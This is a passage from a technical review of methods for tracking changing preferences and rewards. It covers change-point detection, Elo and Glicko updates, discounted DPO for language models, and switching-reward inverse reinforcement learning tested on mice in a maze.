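When there are many options, an observer may have only a few comparisons of each and none between most pairs. Karlé and Tyagi start with the window that theory recommends and widen it until the comparisons link all the options together. In their simulations with 100 options, each option was compared with an average of one to five others at each time point, and the error still fell as the number of time points grew. Widening the window increases the lag, so sparse data can force the observer to use out-of-date choices.

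Another remedy is to pool comparisons across similar options instead of across nearby moments. Lu, Shi and Tian (2025), in *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition*, add a penalty that pulls similar utility paths together, then treat each resulting group of options as a single option and estimate its path again. With 20 options and about five comparisons per pair within a bandwidth, this reduced Kernel Rank Centrality's error from 0.128 to 0.047 in one simulation and from 0.121 to 0.036 in another. Both simulations contained real groups of similar options, which favours the method. If an agent's utilities were evenly spread, grouping would erase real differences.

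The groups have to be based on whole utility paths rather than averages, because an option whose utility is rising and one whose utility is falling can have the same average over the period. In the second simulation, a static grouping method separated 64% of the pairs that belonged to different groups, while the dynamic method separated all of them.

### Why windows blur abrupt switches

All these estimators assume gradual change. Suppose instead that the utility difference switches abruptly from +1 to −1, and the observer estimates it from the last 200 choices. Fifty choices after the switch, three quarters of the window still predates it, and the estimate is about +0.47. The estimate reaches zero after 100 choices and −1 only after 200. If the observer later reconstructs the path with a centred window, the estimate starts to fall 100 choices before the switch. With either window, the estimate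 changes gradually over 200 choices, so the switch looks like drift.

A method that looks for switches can respond much sooner. If the observer knew both utility differences, each choice after the switch would add an average of 0.46 to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the new difference, so ten choices would typically favour a switch by about 100 to 1.

Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, treat utilities as constant between an unknown number of switches. They divide the record into segments, fit a Bradley–Terry model to each, and choose the division that minimizes

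(total negative log-likelihood) + γ × (number of segments).

The penalty γ, chosen by cross-validation, prevents the method from adding a segment for every random streak. A second step adjusts each switch point using the data around it.

They simulated between 10 and 100 options with two or three switches, 500 to 2,000 comparisons apart. The method found the right number of switches in all 400 trials, and its largest error in locating them averaged between 9 and 13 comparisons. These were easy cases, since each switch rearranged the entire ranking or large blocks of it. The theoretical bound on the location error is inversely proportional to the squared size of the jump, summed over all options, so a switch that affects a single option is much harder to find.

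When preferences drift gradually, this method makes the opposite mistake and estimates a series of sudden switches. Real records may contain both kinds of change. Li and colleagues found seven switches in NBA results from 1980 to 2016. One came in 1998, when Michael Jordan retired and the Chicago Bulls' estimated utility fell from 0.97 to −1.18. Tian and colleagues fitted smooth curves to later seasons of the same league and predicted games about as well as Elo.

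Lu and colleagues combine the two approaches by letting utilities vary smoothly while the grouping of options changes at a few distinct times. The observer supplies a list of candidate times for these changes, such as the ends of seasons and the deadlines for trading players. With about four comparisons per pair within a bandwidth, the method estimated the number of changes correctly in 99.8% of trials in one simulation and 80.4% in another. For a person, the list could include events that might have changed their preferences, such as a new job or the birth of a child.

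## Updating the estimate after every choice

An observer who uses a moving window has to store recent choices and refit the model as new ones arrive. A running update needs only the current estimate, which the observer corrects after each choice:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (observed choice − predicted probability)

The estimate is the utility of A minus the utility of B. Each choice changes it by η × (observed choice − predicted probability of A), where η is the step size. The observed choice counts as 1 for A and 0 for B, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the predicted probability. Arpad Elo's rating system for chess players updates ratings this way.

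Surprising choices move the estimate most. If the current estimate is 2, the model gives A a probability of 0.88. With a step of 0.19, a choice of A raises the estimate by only 0.02, while a choice of B lowers it by 0.17. If 2 is the correct value, these movements cancel out on average.

Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, explains the rule as a form of maximum-likelihood estimation. The difference between the observed choice and the predicted probability is the slope of that choice's log-likelihood, so each update moves the estimate a small step in the direction that increases it. This is exact only for the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, and the rule is an approximation for the normal curve, which Elo himself used. According to *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019), the rule takes a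 single step on the latest result instead of repeating many steps over all the past results.

With many options, the observer raises the estimated utility of the chosen option by the step size µ times the surprise and lowers that of the rejected option by the same amount. The difference between the two estimates therefore changes by twice that amount, which corresponds to η = 2µ. The estimates for all other options stay the same.

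### Shrinking and constant steps

Near indifference, the probability of choosing A changes by about a quarter as much as the utility difference does. Each update therefore removes about η/4 of the current error on average, and the randomness of the choice adds some new error.

If utilities are fixed, the observer can eliminate the error by shrinking the step over time. With a step of 4/t at choice t, all choices near indifference count equally, and the variance falls as 4/t, as it does for maximum likelihood. With smaller steps, the estimate can converge much more slowly. With a step of 1/t, an error in the starting value shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many choices. With a step of 1/t², the estimate can never move more than about 1.64 from its starting value.

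A shrinking step fails when utilities change. If the utility difference drifts by 0.001 per choice, an estimate with a step of 4/t, where t is the number of choices so far, is about 0.5 behind after 1,000 choices, and the gap keeps growing. If the difference instead switches from +1 to −1 after 200 choices, the estimate takes roughly another 220 choices to reach zero, and it takes longer if the switch comes later.

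With a constant step of 0.19, the estimate reaches zero about 16 choices after the switch, however long the record is, but it never settles on a fixed value. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) proves that ratings with a constant step converge exponentially fast to a stationary distribution, meaning a stable pattern of fluctuation. This distribution narrows to a single point as the step approaches zero. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) points out that its average is biased, even with only two players. For a true difference of 1 and a step of 0.19, the average estimate is only about 0.02 too high, while the fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.31.

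### The best constant step

The best step balances noise against lag. Each choice near indifference adds η²/4 to the variance of the estimate, and each update removes a share of about η/2 of the existing variance. The two balance when the variance is η/2. If the difference drifts by v per choice, the lag grows until each update makes up exactly v of it, which happens when the lag is 4v/η. The mean squared error is therefore about

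η/2 + 16v²/η².

It is lowest at η = 4v^(2/3). The next table shows the effect of the step when v = 0.01.

| Step | Noise (standard deviation) | Lag | Typical error | Choices to remove half of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 55 |
| 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 28 |
| 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 15 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 7 |

Under steady drift, the running update with the best step has a typical error of √3 × v^(1/3), the same as the best moving window. Unlike the window, it doesn't require storing past choices.

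If the difference follows a random walk whose steps have a standard deviation of σ, the best η is 2σ. For σ = 0.01, the best η is 0.02 and the typical error is 0.14. As with windows, the setting for steady drift is safer when the kind of drift is unknown, because with η = 0.02 the estimate would lag behind the steady drift by 2.

A step size that works well when the agent is nearly indifferent corrects errors slowly when the agent has a strong preference. When the utilities differ by 3, the estimate is just as noisy, but halving a small error takes about 80 choices instead of 15, because the agent picks the same option almost every time.

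### Rankings and predictions from noisy estimates

The permanent error matters most when an observer uses the estimates to rank options. Szczecinski simulated 30 players with fixed skills on the chess scale, where 174 points equal one Bradley–Terry unit. With steps averaging 20 points, the theoretical variance of each rating was 1,740 and the simulated variance was 1,762. With steps of 60 points, the theoretical variance was 5,220 and the simulated variance was 5,807. Ratings converged after about 70 to 100 matches per player with the smaller steps, and after a third as many with the larger ones.

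With a step of 16 points, the error in the difference between two chess ratings has a standard deviation of 53 points. Szczecinski notes that neighbouring players among the world's top 20 were less than 20 points apart in March 2026. If the errors are normal, a 20-point lead gives only a 65% probability that the higher-rated player is better.

Noise also makes predictions overconfident, because large estimated differences are partly due to chance. Dividing the estimated difference by a factor above 1 before predicting a choice corrects for this. In the simulation, the theoretical factor was 1.10 for the smaller steps and 1.40 for the larger ones, close to the values of 1.13 and 1.45 that best fitted the results. Dividing by 1.40 turns an estimated difference of 1 into a choice probability of 0.67 instead of 0.73. The correction improved predictions noticeably only for the larger steps. Using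 the factor in the update rule itself would not help, because it would only rescale all the utilities.

A best-fitting factor below 1 is a sign that the estimates are still too close to their starting values. Szczecinski applied this approach to six years of the FIFA men's football ranking and found that the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had not converged. An observer who asks about many options, each only occasionally, could easily have the same problem.

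### Letting uncertainty set the step

A constant step is too small at the beginning, when the observer knows almost nothing, and too small again after a long gap without choices. The Kalman filter from the imputation loop avoids both problems, and a version of it can use the choices directly. With C and q again as the variance of the estimate and the drift variance, and p as the predicted probability of A, the variance after a choice is

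C_new = 1 / [ 1/(C + q) + p(1 − p) ],

and the estimate changes by C_new × (observed choice − p). This is the Elo rule with the current variance as its step.

Suppose the variance starts at 1 and the agent is nearly indifferent. Without drift, the steps are 0.80, 0.67, 0.57 and so on, approaching the 4/t rule for fixed utilities. If q is 0.0001, as in the random walk with σ = 0.01, the step shrinks to 0.02, the best constant step for this walk, and stays there. If the agent then makes no choices for 1,000 steps of the walk, the variance rises to 0.12, so the next choice moves the estimate about six times as far as before.

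Glicko, a rating system by the statistician Mark Glickman, applies the same idea to every player separately. Each rating has a deviation that falls as results come in and grows while the player is inactive. A new player starts with a deviation of 350 points, or about two Bradley–Terry units. Glicko also gives less weight to results against opponents whose ratings are uncertain. Beating a new player raises an established player's rating by about a third less than beating an equally rated opponent whose rating is well known. Similarly, choosing A over an option whose utility is uncertain should change A's estimated utility less than choosing A over one whose utility is well known.

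The variance depends on how many choices the observer has seen, when they were made, and how informative they were, but not on whether the predictions were right. After a preference switches from +1 to −1, a filter whose step has settled near 0.02 therefore needs roughly 140 choices to bring its estimate down to zero. Glicko-2, a later version of Glicko, partly addresses this delay by estimating a volatility for each player, which rises when results are more surprising than the ratings imply.

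### Tracking a reward that jumps

A constant step can also track an entire reward function. *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2021) studies inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour, when the observed agents are still improving their behaviour. Each agent starts at a random point θ and repeatedly changes θ by a small step ε times a noisy measurement of the reward's slope at θ. The observer can calculate these measurements from the agent's successive positions, up to the unknown factor ε.

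The observer keeps a point α and updates it after each observation. If the agents' starting points are spread evenly over a region of size 1, the update is

new α = α + µ × (β/2) × k × (observed slope) + √µ × (random noise).

Here µ is the observer's step size, β is ε/µ, and k is a kernel weight that is large when the agent is close to α and small when it is far from it. The weight is necessary because the observer needs the slope at α but can see it only where the agents are. The update also includes a correction for uneven starting points.

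The point α keeps wandering, but it spends more time where the reward is higher. In the long run, the density of its positions is proportional to e^(βR), so the logarithm of a histogram of those positions gives βR plus a constant. If α is near one outcome 2.7 times as often as it is near another, βR is higher by about 1 at the first. The reward's unit is arbitrary because the observer doesn't know ε, and its zero point is arbitrary too, as with utilities estimated from choices.

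In a test with a fixed reward, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) compares the estimated distributions of two unknowns with those from a standard sampling method. The total variation distances, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, were 0.026 and 0.031. A version that could measure the slope exactly at α had distances of 0.021 and 0.023, so having to rely on the agents' positions reduced accuracy only slightly.

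Krishnamurthy and Yin then let the reward jump between several functions according to a Markov chain that neither the agents nor the observer can see. The result depends on the size of the observer's step relative to the jump rate, as both approach zero:

- If the step is much larger than the jump rate, the reward is effectively constant while the estimator adapts.
- If the step and the jump rate are of the same order, the estimator at every moment follows the slope of the current reward, and its motion switches when the reward does.
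- If the step is much smaller than the jump rate, the estimator responds only to the average reward. If one outcome is better by 1 for 70% of the time and worse by 1 for the rest, it appears to be better by a steady 0.4.

Tracking therefore requires a step at least comparable to the jump rate. But a step "of the same order" as the jump rate could be equal to it or 100 times larger, and the theorem does not give the error for any particular step. In practice the step should probably be much larger than the jump rate, because the observer reads the reward from a histogram and α needs time to explore all the outcomes between jumps.

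The Elo rule shows how much the ratio can matter. Suppose a utility difference jumps between +1 and −1 with probability r at each choice. Using the approximation for near-indifference, the mean squared error is about

η/2 + 8r/(η + 8r).

If jumps occur once every 1,000 choices on average, the best step is about 0.12, which is 120 times the jump rate and gives a typical error of 0.35. A step equal to the jump rate gives a typical error of 0.94, hardly better than the error of 1 from always guessing zero.

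The tracking theorem doesn't apply directly to ordinary choices, because observers of people or language models rarely see anything like the slope of a reward. Krishnamurthy's 2025 account restates the theorem but leaves the speed of convergence as an open question.

### What low regret leaves open

Other guarantees for changing preferences concern regret, the extra loss an estimator accumulates relative to a benchmark. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (Jinho Cha, 2025) derives such guarantees for a setting in which a decision-maker repeatedly divides limited resources, such as hospital beds, to minimize a weighted cost, and an observer tries to infer the hidden weights from the allocations.

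If an allocation is optimal, no small change that still uses up the same scarce resources can lower the cost, so the slope of the cost along such changes is zero. For any guess at the weights, the observer can calculate this slope and use its squared length as the loss. After the t-th allocation, the observer moves the guess in the direction that reduces the loss, with a step proportional to 1/√t.

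Let T be the number of allocations. Compared with the best fixed weights in hindsight, the total regret grows at most in proportion to √T. Compared with weights that move over time, it grows at most in proportion to

√T × (1 + V),

where V is the total distance the weights travel. The average regret per allocation is thus certain to approach zero only if V grows more slowly than √T. Under steady drift V grows in proportion to T, and the bound guarantees nothing.

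The shrinking step is partly responsible for the slow recovery. Near indifference, the Elo rule with a step of 1/√t takes about 30 choices to halve an error that arises at choice 100, and about 280 to halve one that arises at choice 10,000. In Cha's simulations, the estimator took 146 periods to recover from the largest shock in one allocation problem, and in the other it did not recover within the 200 periods observed.

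Low regret also doesn't imply accurate utilities, because errors in the utilities add regret only to the extent that they make the observed choices harder to predict. Suppose the true utility difference is 0 and the estimate is 1. With the negative log-likelihood as the loss, the expected regret is 0.12 per choice. If the true difference is 4 and the estimate is 5, the error in utility is just as large, but the expected regret is only 0.007. An option that the agent never faces adds no regret, however wrong its estimated utility is.

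Cha gives a formula for the connection. When the slope depends linearly on the weights, the error in the weights is at most

(√loss + δ) / s,

where δ measures the disturbance in the observed decision and s measures how strongly the slope responds to the weights. If δ is zero and the loss is 0.01, the weights are within 0.1 of the truth when s is 1, but they could be off by 1 when s is 0.1. If some change in the weights leaves the slope unaffected, even a perfect fit doesn't determine them. In a simulation of that case without any noise, the average errors were 2.4 and 3.2 in the two problems, compared with about 10^(−15) when the weights were identifiable.

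In the drift simulations, too, low regret did not mean accurate weights. In the problem modeled on an electricity network, at the slowest drift, the total regret was only 1.1, but the weights were off by 1.78 on average, a large error given that each of the three weights lies between 0 and 2. In the problem modeled on a hospital, the regret was 163 and the average error 0.90, although the losses in the two problems have different scales.

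In simulations that combined drift, noise and a shock, Cha also compared an estimator that links neighbouring periods with one that starts over each period and one that never changes its weights. Regret here means how much worse decisions are when they are based on the estimated weights.

| Problem | Estimator | Average error in weights | Decision regret | Estimated movement ÷ true movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
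| Hospital | Linked periods | 1.32 | 1,215 | 0.96 |
| Hospital | Separate periods | 1.30 | 1,917 | 57.9 |
| Hospital | Fixed weights | 1.78 | 2,480 | 0 |
| Network | Linked periods | 2.51 | 2,503 | 0.64 |
| Network | Separate periods | 3.08 | 2,998 | 94.9 |
| Network | Fixed weights | 3.17 | 3,447 | 0 |

In the hospital problem, starting afresh in each period gave the same average error as linking the periods, but it made the weights appear to move 58 times as far as they did. This would have badly misled an observer who wanted to know how much preferences had changed. Regret is a better measure than utility error for someone who only needs to make good decisions on the agent's behalf.

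### Discounting old comparisons when training language models

With a constant step size η, the weight on older choices declines exponentially. When the chooser is nearly indifferent between the options, a choice made k choices ago counts (1 − η/4)^k times as much as the latest one, so a step size of 0.2 gives a discount factor of 0.95 per choice. An observer who has the complete record can apply the same weights directly when fitting a model.

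Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for language models. They start from direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. DPO treats

τ × log(probability of a response under the trained model / its probability under the original model)

as the response's reward, where τ is a constant. Training adjusts the model so that differences between these rewards predict people's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. The modified method, NS-DPO, multiplies the loss for a comparison made at time t by γ^(T−t−1), where T is the present and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 time steps.

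Son and colleagues prove a bound on regret, here the reward lost by using the trained model instead of the best one for current preferences. If the rewards are linear in d features and the preference parameters travel a total distance B, the recommended discount factor is

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)),

and the bound is proportional to d × √B × n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. With B fixed, halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. Under steady drift B grows along with n, so the bound increases instead of falling.

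The first test of NS-DPO used simulated preferences that stayed constant for 33 time steps, rotated gradually over the next 33 and then stayed constant again, with 20 comparisons per step. The formula gives a recommended γ of about 0.94 for this case. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of new comparisons correctly for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worse. A moving window eventually did as well if it covered only the final stable period, but it took more training steps and was more sensitive to the window's length.

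The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b, a small language model from 2023, on three datasets with artificial drift:

- **A sudden change of judge.** One reward model labelled the earlier comparisons and another labelled the later ones. Ordinary DPO often learned the old preferences when the change came late and affected most of the comparisons, while NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy.
- **From helpfulness to safety.** The labels first favoured helpful responses and later safe ones. NS-DPO was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than DPO when the shift was gradual.
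- **From one country's opinions to another's.** The labels moved gradually from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO scored above 60% and the undiscounted methods around 55%. Adding the date to each prompt without discounting did not help much.

Arithmetic explains the first result. If the judge changes with 20 of 100 time steps left, only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, but with γ = 0.95 those comparisons carry about 65% of the weight. If the change came in the last 13 steps, the old comparisons would still carry most of the weight. In the experiments on helpfulness and safety with a sudden change, the researchers used the date of the change to set γ, which an observer of real people often couldn't do.

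NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift, but discounting still loses information about fixed utilities. With γ = 0.95 and 100 equal time steps, the weighted record is only as informative about them as 39% of the comparisons would be with equal weights, so standard errors would be 1.6 times as large. This loss could easily go undetected in the test, since accuracy depends only on which of two responses gets the higher reward and not on how far apart the rewards are.

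These experiments used only simulated drift, so they don't show how fast real preferences change or which γ would suit them. The method also updates the model only once, at the end of the record. As Son and colleagues acknowledge, people who use the model later will get one trained on their past preferences.

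## Recovering changing rewards from sequences of actions

Most of the methods so far treat a choice as a judgement of the options available at that moment. But a mouse in a maze may turn left at a junction because of what lies three turns ahead. To find out what the mouse values, an observer has to separate the reward of the turn itself from the rewards the mouse expects later. If the mouse starts out thirsty and later wants to go home, the observer also has to work out when its goal changed.

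Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) traditionally assumes one fixed reward function. Several newer methods let the reward change within a sequence of actions, and researchers have tested most of them on the same recordings of mice.

### Rewards now and rewards later

The agent moves between states, such as the junctions of a maze. Write r_t(s, a) for the reward of taking action a in state s at step t. The agent does not act on this reward alone but on the total

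Q_t(s, a) = r_t(s, a) + γ × (expected V_(t+1) of the next state).

V is the value of a state, which covers everything the agent expects from there on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent picks action a with probability

e^(Q_t(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(Q_t(s, b)), and V_t(s) = log Σ_b e^(Q_t(s, b)).

With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model with Q in place of utility. An observer can therefore estimate differences in Q with the usual methods. To get the reward, the observer must then subtract the expected future value, which is difficult because it depends on later rewards that the observer doesn't know either. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) recovers changing rewards by this kind of subtraction, but only for discrete states, because the values are otherwise too hard to compute.

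### Many reward histories for the same behaviour

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use a result from 2021 that shows how much freedom this leaves. Take any policy, meaning the probability of each action in each state at each step, and suppose that no probability is zero. Now choose any numbers at all for the values V_t(s), except that the value after the last step is zero. The reward

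r_t(s, a) = log(probability of a in s at step t) + V_t(s) − γ × (expected V_(t+1) of the next state)

makes that policy optimal, and it is the only reward that does so with those values. If rewards may change at every step, each choice of values gives a different reward history, and even unlimited data could not tell them apart.

For example, suppose a mouse moves between its home and a water port for two steps, and γ = 1. Wherever it is, it chooses the port 73% of the time at the first step and 50% of the time at the second. Let x be how much more being at the port is worth than being at home when the second step begins. The mouse has no preference between its actions at that step, so x must be a reward for being at the port, whatever the mouse does next. At the first step, the log-odds of choosing the port are 1. Expected later reward accounts for x of this, so the reward for the trip itself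 is 1 − x.

| Assumed x | Reward for heading to the port at step 1 | Reward for being at the port at step 2 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | The mouse wanted to go to the port, then lost interest |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | The mouse liked being at the port throughout |
| 3 | −2 | 3 | The mouse disliked the trip but expected a larger reward |

All three rows predict the same choices. In the second row, the reward function can be identical at both steps, so the observer can't tell whether the mouse's preferences changed. Any method that returns a single answer has to add an assumption. For example, assuming that rewards depend only on where the mouse is, not on what it does, would force x to be 1 here. The methods below mostly rely on assumptions about how rewards change.

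### A few maps with drifting weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that the reward at every step is a mixture of a few fixed maps:

r_t(s) = Σ_k (weight of map k at step t) × (reward of state s on map k).

One map might reward only the water port and another only home. The weights on these maps follow a random walk, so they drift smoothly as the animal becomes less thirsty or more tired. For a maze with 127 states and a trip of 20 steps, two maps and their weights require 294 numbers, while a separate reward for every state and step would require 2,540.

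The method, dynamic IRL, alternates between the maps and the weights:

1. Start with random maps and weights.
2. Add up the weighted maps at each step and calculate the policy of an agent with that reward.
3. Adjust the maps to make the observed actions more probable, with a penalty on large rewards.
4. Recalculate the policies and adjust the weights in the same way, with a penalty on large changes from one step to the next.
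5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

Ashwood and colleagues choose the number of maps, the discount factor and the strength of both penalties by how well the fitted model predicts held-out trips.

The second step implicitly assumes that the agent, at each moment, expects its current reward to last forever, so a thirsty mouse plans as though it will always be thirsty. If a mouse heads home early because it knows it will soon be tired, dynamic IRL will estimate its rewards as if it were already tired. Shehab and colleagues instead assume that the agent foresees every change in its reward.

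Ashwood and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent in a grid of 25 cells, with one map that rewarded home and another that rewarded water. The method accurately recovered the maps, the weights and the rewards from 160 trajectories of 50 steps each, after the researchers aligned the arbitrary zero points and units. The test was favourable because the simulated weights came from the same kind of random walk that the method assumes. Models with two and three maps predicted the held-out trajectories equally well, so the researchers could not identify the true number of maps from predictive accuracy alone.

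### A small set of hidden goals

Other researchers assume that the agent pursues one goal at a time and switches between goals. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, give each goal its own fixed reward function and let a hidden Markov chain determine which goal is active. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), uses expectation–maximization, with the active goals as the missing data. Each round has four parts:

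1. Calculate the policy for each goal from its current reward function.
2. Use the actions before and after each step to calculate the probability that each goal was active at that step.
3. Update the probabilities of starting with each goal and of switching between goals.
4. For each goal, sample steps according to the probabilities from part 2 and solve for a reward function that explains the actions at those steps.

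Because the second part uses each trajectory's own actions, goals can switch at different times in different trajectories.

In Zhu and colleagues' test, a simulated agent set out for a destination in a 25-cell grid. Each time it hit a barrier, it had a 30% chance of changing its goal, either giving up and returning to the start or resuming its trip. As the number of trajectories rose to 1,024, HIQL's predictions on held-out data came close to the best possible, while those of dynamic IRL barely improved. The test favoured HIQL because the agent switched goals abruptly and at unpredictable times.

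*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach in two ways. In its model, SWIRL, the chance of switching can depend on where the agent is, so a mouse may be more likely to change goals at the water port. The reward can depend on the previous state as well as the current one, which matters if a port gives water only once per visit, because then only arriving is rewarding.

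They simulated such an agent for 200 sequences of 500 steps and trained four versions of the model on 80% of them. Only the version with both extensions recovered the rewards accurately. Location-dependent switching was enough to identify the active goal at each step, but the versions without it were less accurate and varied more between runs. The full model also tolerated scrambling of up to 30% of the states and actions in the training set.

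### The fewest switches

Shehab and colleagues look for the reward history with the fewest switches that explains the policy, without assuming a fixed set of goals or a random walk. Their algorithm starts at the final step and finds the longest stretch leading up to it that a single reward function can explain. It marks a switch where that stretch begins, then repeats the search backwards from there. Checking whether one reward function can explain a stretch requires solving a set of linear equations. Each check halves the range of possible switch times, so the algorithm needs only about (number of switches) × log(number of steps) checks.

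Taking the longest possible stretch each time is safe, because the values chosen for a later stretch can't make an earlier one harder to explain. If an observer adds any function g(s) to the values at every step of a stretch, the reward changes by g(s) − γ × (expected g of the next state), which is the same at every step. So if one fixed reward can explain a stretch under one set of later values, some fixed reward can explain it under any other set. The published proof changes the reward only at the end of the stretch, which would itself be a switch, but shifting the values at every step fixes this.

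In the two-step example, the algorithm would find no switch and return the second row of the table. That result would be wrong if the mouse had lost interest in water. In larger environments, a fixed reward should rarely fit by coincidence when the true reward has changed. With 25 cells and five actions, a fixed reward has to satisfy 100 conditions to explain two consecutive steps, and the observer has only 24 differences in value to adjust. When several switch times fit equally well, the algorithm chooses the earliest.

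With real data, the observer has to estimate the policy by counting how often the agent took each action in each state at each step, and allow a margin for error. By Shehab and colleagues' formula, at the 99.99% confidence level they used, the observer needs about 15,000 visits to a state at a given step to estimate the logarithm of a 20% action probability to within 0.1. If the agent visits 25 cells equally often at that step, that takes about 375,000 trajectories.

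The table shows their results for ten simulated reward histories of 50 steps with five switches each. The agreement score is 1 when the estimated intervals match the true ones exactly and averages 0 for random intervals.

| Trajectories | Agreement with the true intervals | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| 400,000 | 0.57 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
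| 2,000,000 | 0.88 | 4.1 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

With too little data, the method misses switches rather than reporting false ones, because the margin for error is wide enough for a history with fewer switches to fit. Finding no switches in a few trajectories is therefore not evidence that preferences were stable.

Dynamic IRL needed only 160 trajectories in a grid of the same size because it assumes that a few maps recur throughout, which leaves far less to estimate. Two maps and 50 steps of weights come to 150 numbers, whereas a separate policy for every cell and step has 5,000 free probabilities. The assumption helps an observer only if it is true. The simulated tasks also differed, so the trajectory counts don't measure the two methods' relative efficiency.

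### Mice in a labyrinth

The main test on real data uses recordings from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Two groups of ten mice moved freely through a dark maze with 127 nodes for seven hours. One group was thirsty and could get water at one end point, at most once every 90 seconds. The other group was not thirsty and had no water port.

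Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select trips with similar routes and timing, which gave 200 trips by thirsty mice and 207 by the other mice. For the thirsty mice, dynamic IRL found a water map and a home map. Water was the most rewarding place at first, but home overtook it after about six seconds. For the other mice, it found a home map and an "explore" map that rewarded many places in the maze but not home. On the held-out 20% of trips, dynamic IRL predicted the mice's actions far better than two methods with fixed rewards.

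The selection of trips probably shaped these results. Each mouse made more than 100 trips, so the 200 selected are at most about a fifth of the thirsty mice's total. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the animals spent 90% of their time in the maze exploring, yet neither of the thirsty mice's two maps represents exploration.

Zhu and colleagues fitted HIQL to the same selected trips and also found two goals in each group, which they called "thirsty" and "tired" in one and "exploring" and "tired" in the other. HIQL's predictions were better than dynamic IRL's in both groups. Once a mouse was "tired", it rarely changed back.

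Ke and colleagues avoided the selection by cutting the thirsty group's records into 238 sequences of 500 steps. SWIRL found water, home and explore goals without information about the location of the port or entrance. Under the explore goal, a mouse at the port gained more from leaving (1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1) than from staying (0.4), which makes sense given the 90-second wait. Versions of the model without the two extensions divided the same records into many short segments, including "water" segments in which the mouse never visited the port. An observer who leaves out relevant history can thus mistake a stable preference for a rapidly changing one.

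*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the Markov chain with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the trajectory from step to step. The chance of each goal can then depend on experience that builds up over a long time, such as fatigue. The next table shows how well the model, PRISM, predicted held-out actions in the 238 sequences. The last column converts each score into a typical probability, as in the study of household purchases.

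| Model | Log-likelihood per action | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among four actions | −1.39 | 0.25 |
| One fixed reward | −0.87 | 0.42 |
| SWIRL, three goals | −0.73 | 0.48 |
| PRISM, two goals | −0.76 | 0.47 |
| PRISM, three goals | −0.65 | 0.52 |
| PRISM, six goals | −0.52 | 0.59 |

PRISM's scores are probably too high. In the mouse experiment, the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse took at that step, which is the action the model is supposed to predict. With four goals, each favouring a different action, the network could score almost perfectly by picking the goal that favours the action in its input. This may be why the score keeps rising with the number of goals, and it makes PRISM's lead over SWIRL hard to interpret. SWIRL's improvement over a model with one fixed reward is better evidence that the mice's goals changed.

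### Gradual or abrupt change

Zhu and colleagues conclude from HIQL's better predictions that animals' goals change in steps and not smoothly, but HIQL and dynamic IRL also differ in how they solve for rewards. In the simulated grid, HIQL predicted better even when both methods had only one goal, so some of its advantage comes from that difference. The researchers also ran HIQL from ten starting points and kept the run with the best score on the test data, which makes that score too optimistic.

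A more important difference is that dynamic IRL uses the same sequence of weights for every trip. Suppose each mouse switches abruptly from water to home, at times spread evenly between the third and ninth seconds of the trip. By the sixth second, half the mice have switched, so the shared weight on water falls smoothly even though no mouse changed gradually. HIQL's estimated probability of the "thirsty" goal, averaged over all 200 trips, also falls gradually. Zhu and colleagues tried to improve dynamic IRL by letting its weights change more between steps, but this made little difference, as one would expect if the problem was that all trips shared the same weights.

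HIQL may therefore predict better only because the timing differed between trips. A fairer test would compare it with a model in which the weights drift smoothly but separately on each trip, but none of these papers includes such a model. The fewest-switch method would not help, because it also combines all trajectories by step number and so requires the switches to occur at the same step in every trajectory.

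PRISM does not settle the matter either. Its network gives each goal a probability that can jump or change slowly, but Sheng and colleagues penalized rapid changes in the labyrinth experiment. Their simulated agent shows how gradual and sudden changes could occur together. Each barrier adds to a hidden count of the agent's frustrations and raises its chance of giving up by 15 percentage points, so the frustration builds gradually but the goal changes all at once. Thirst could work the same way in mice.

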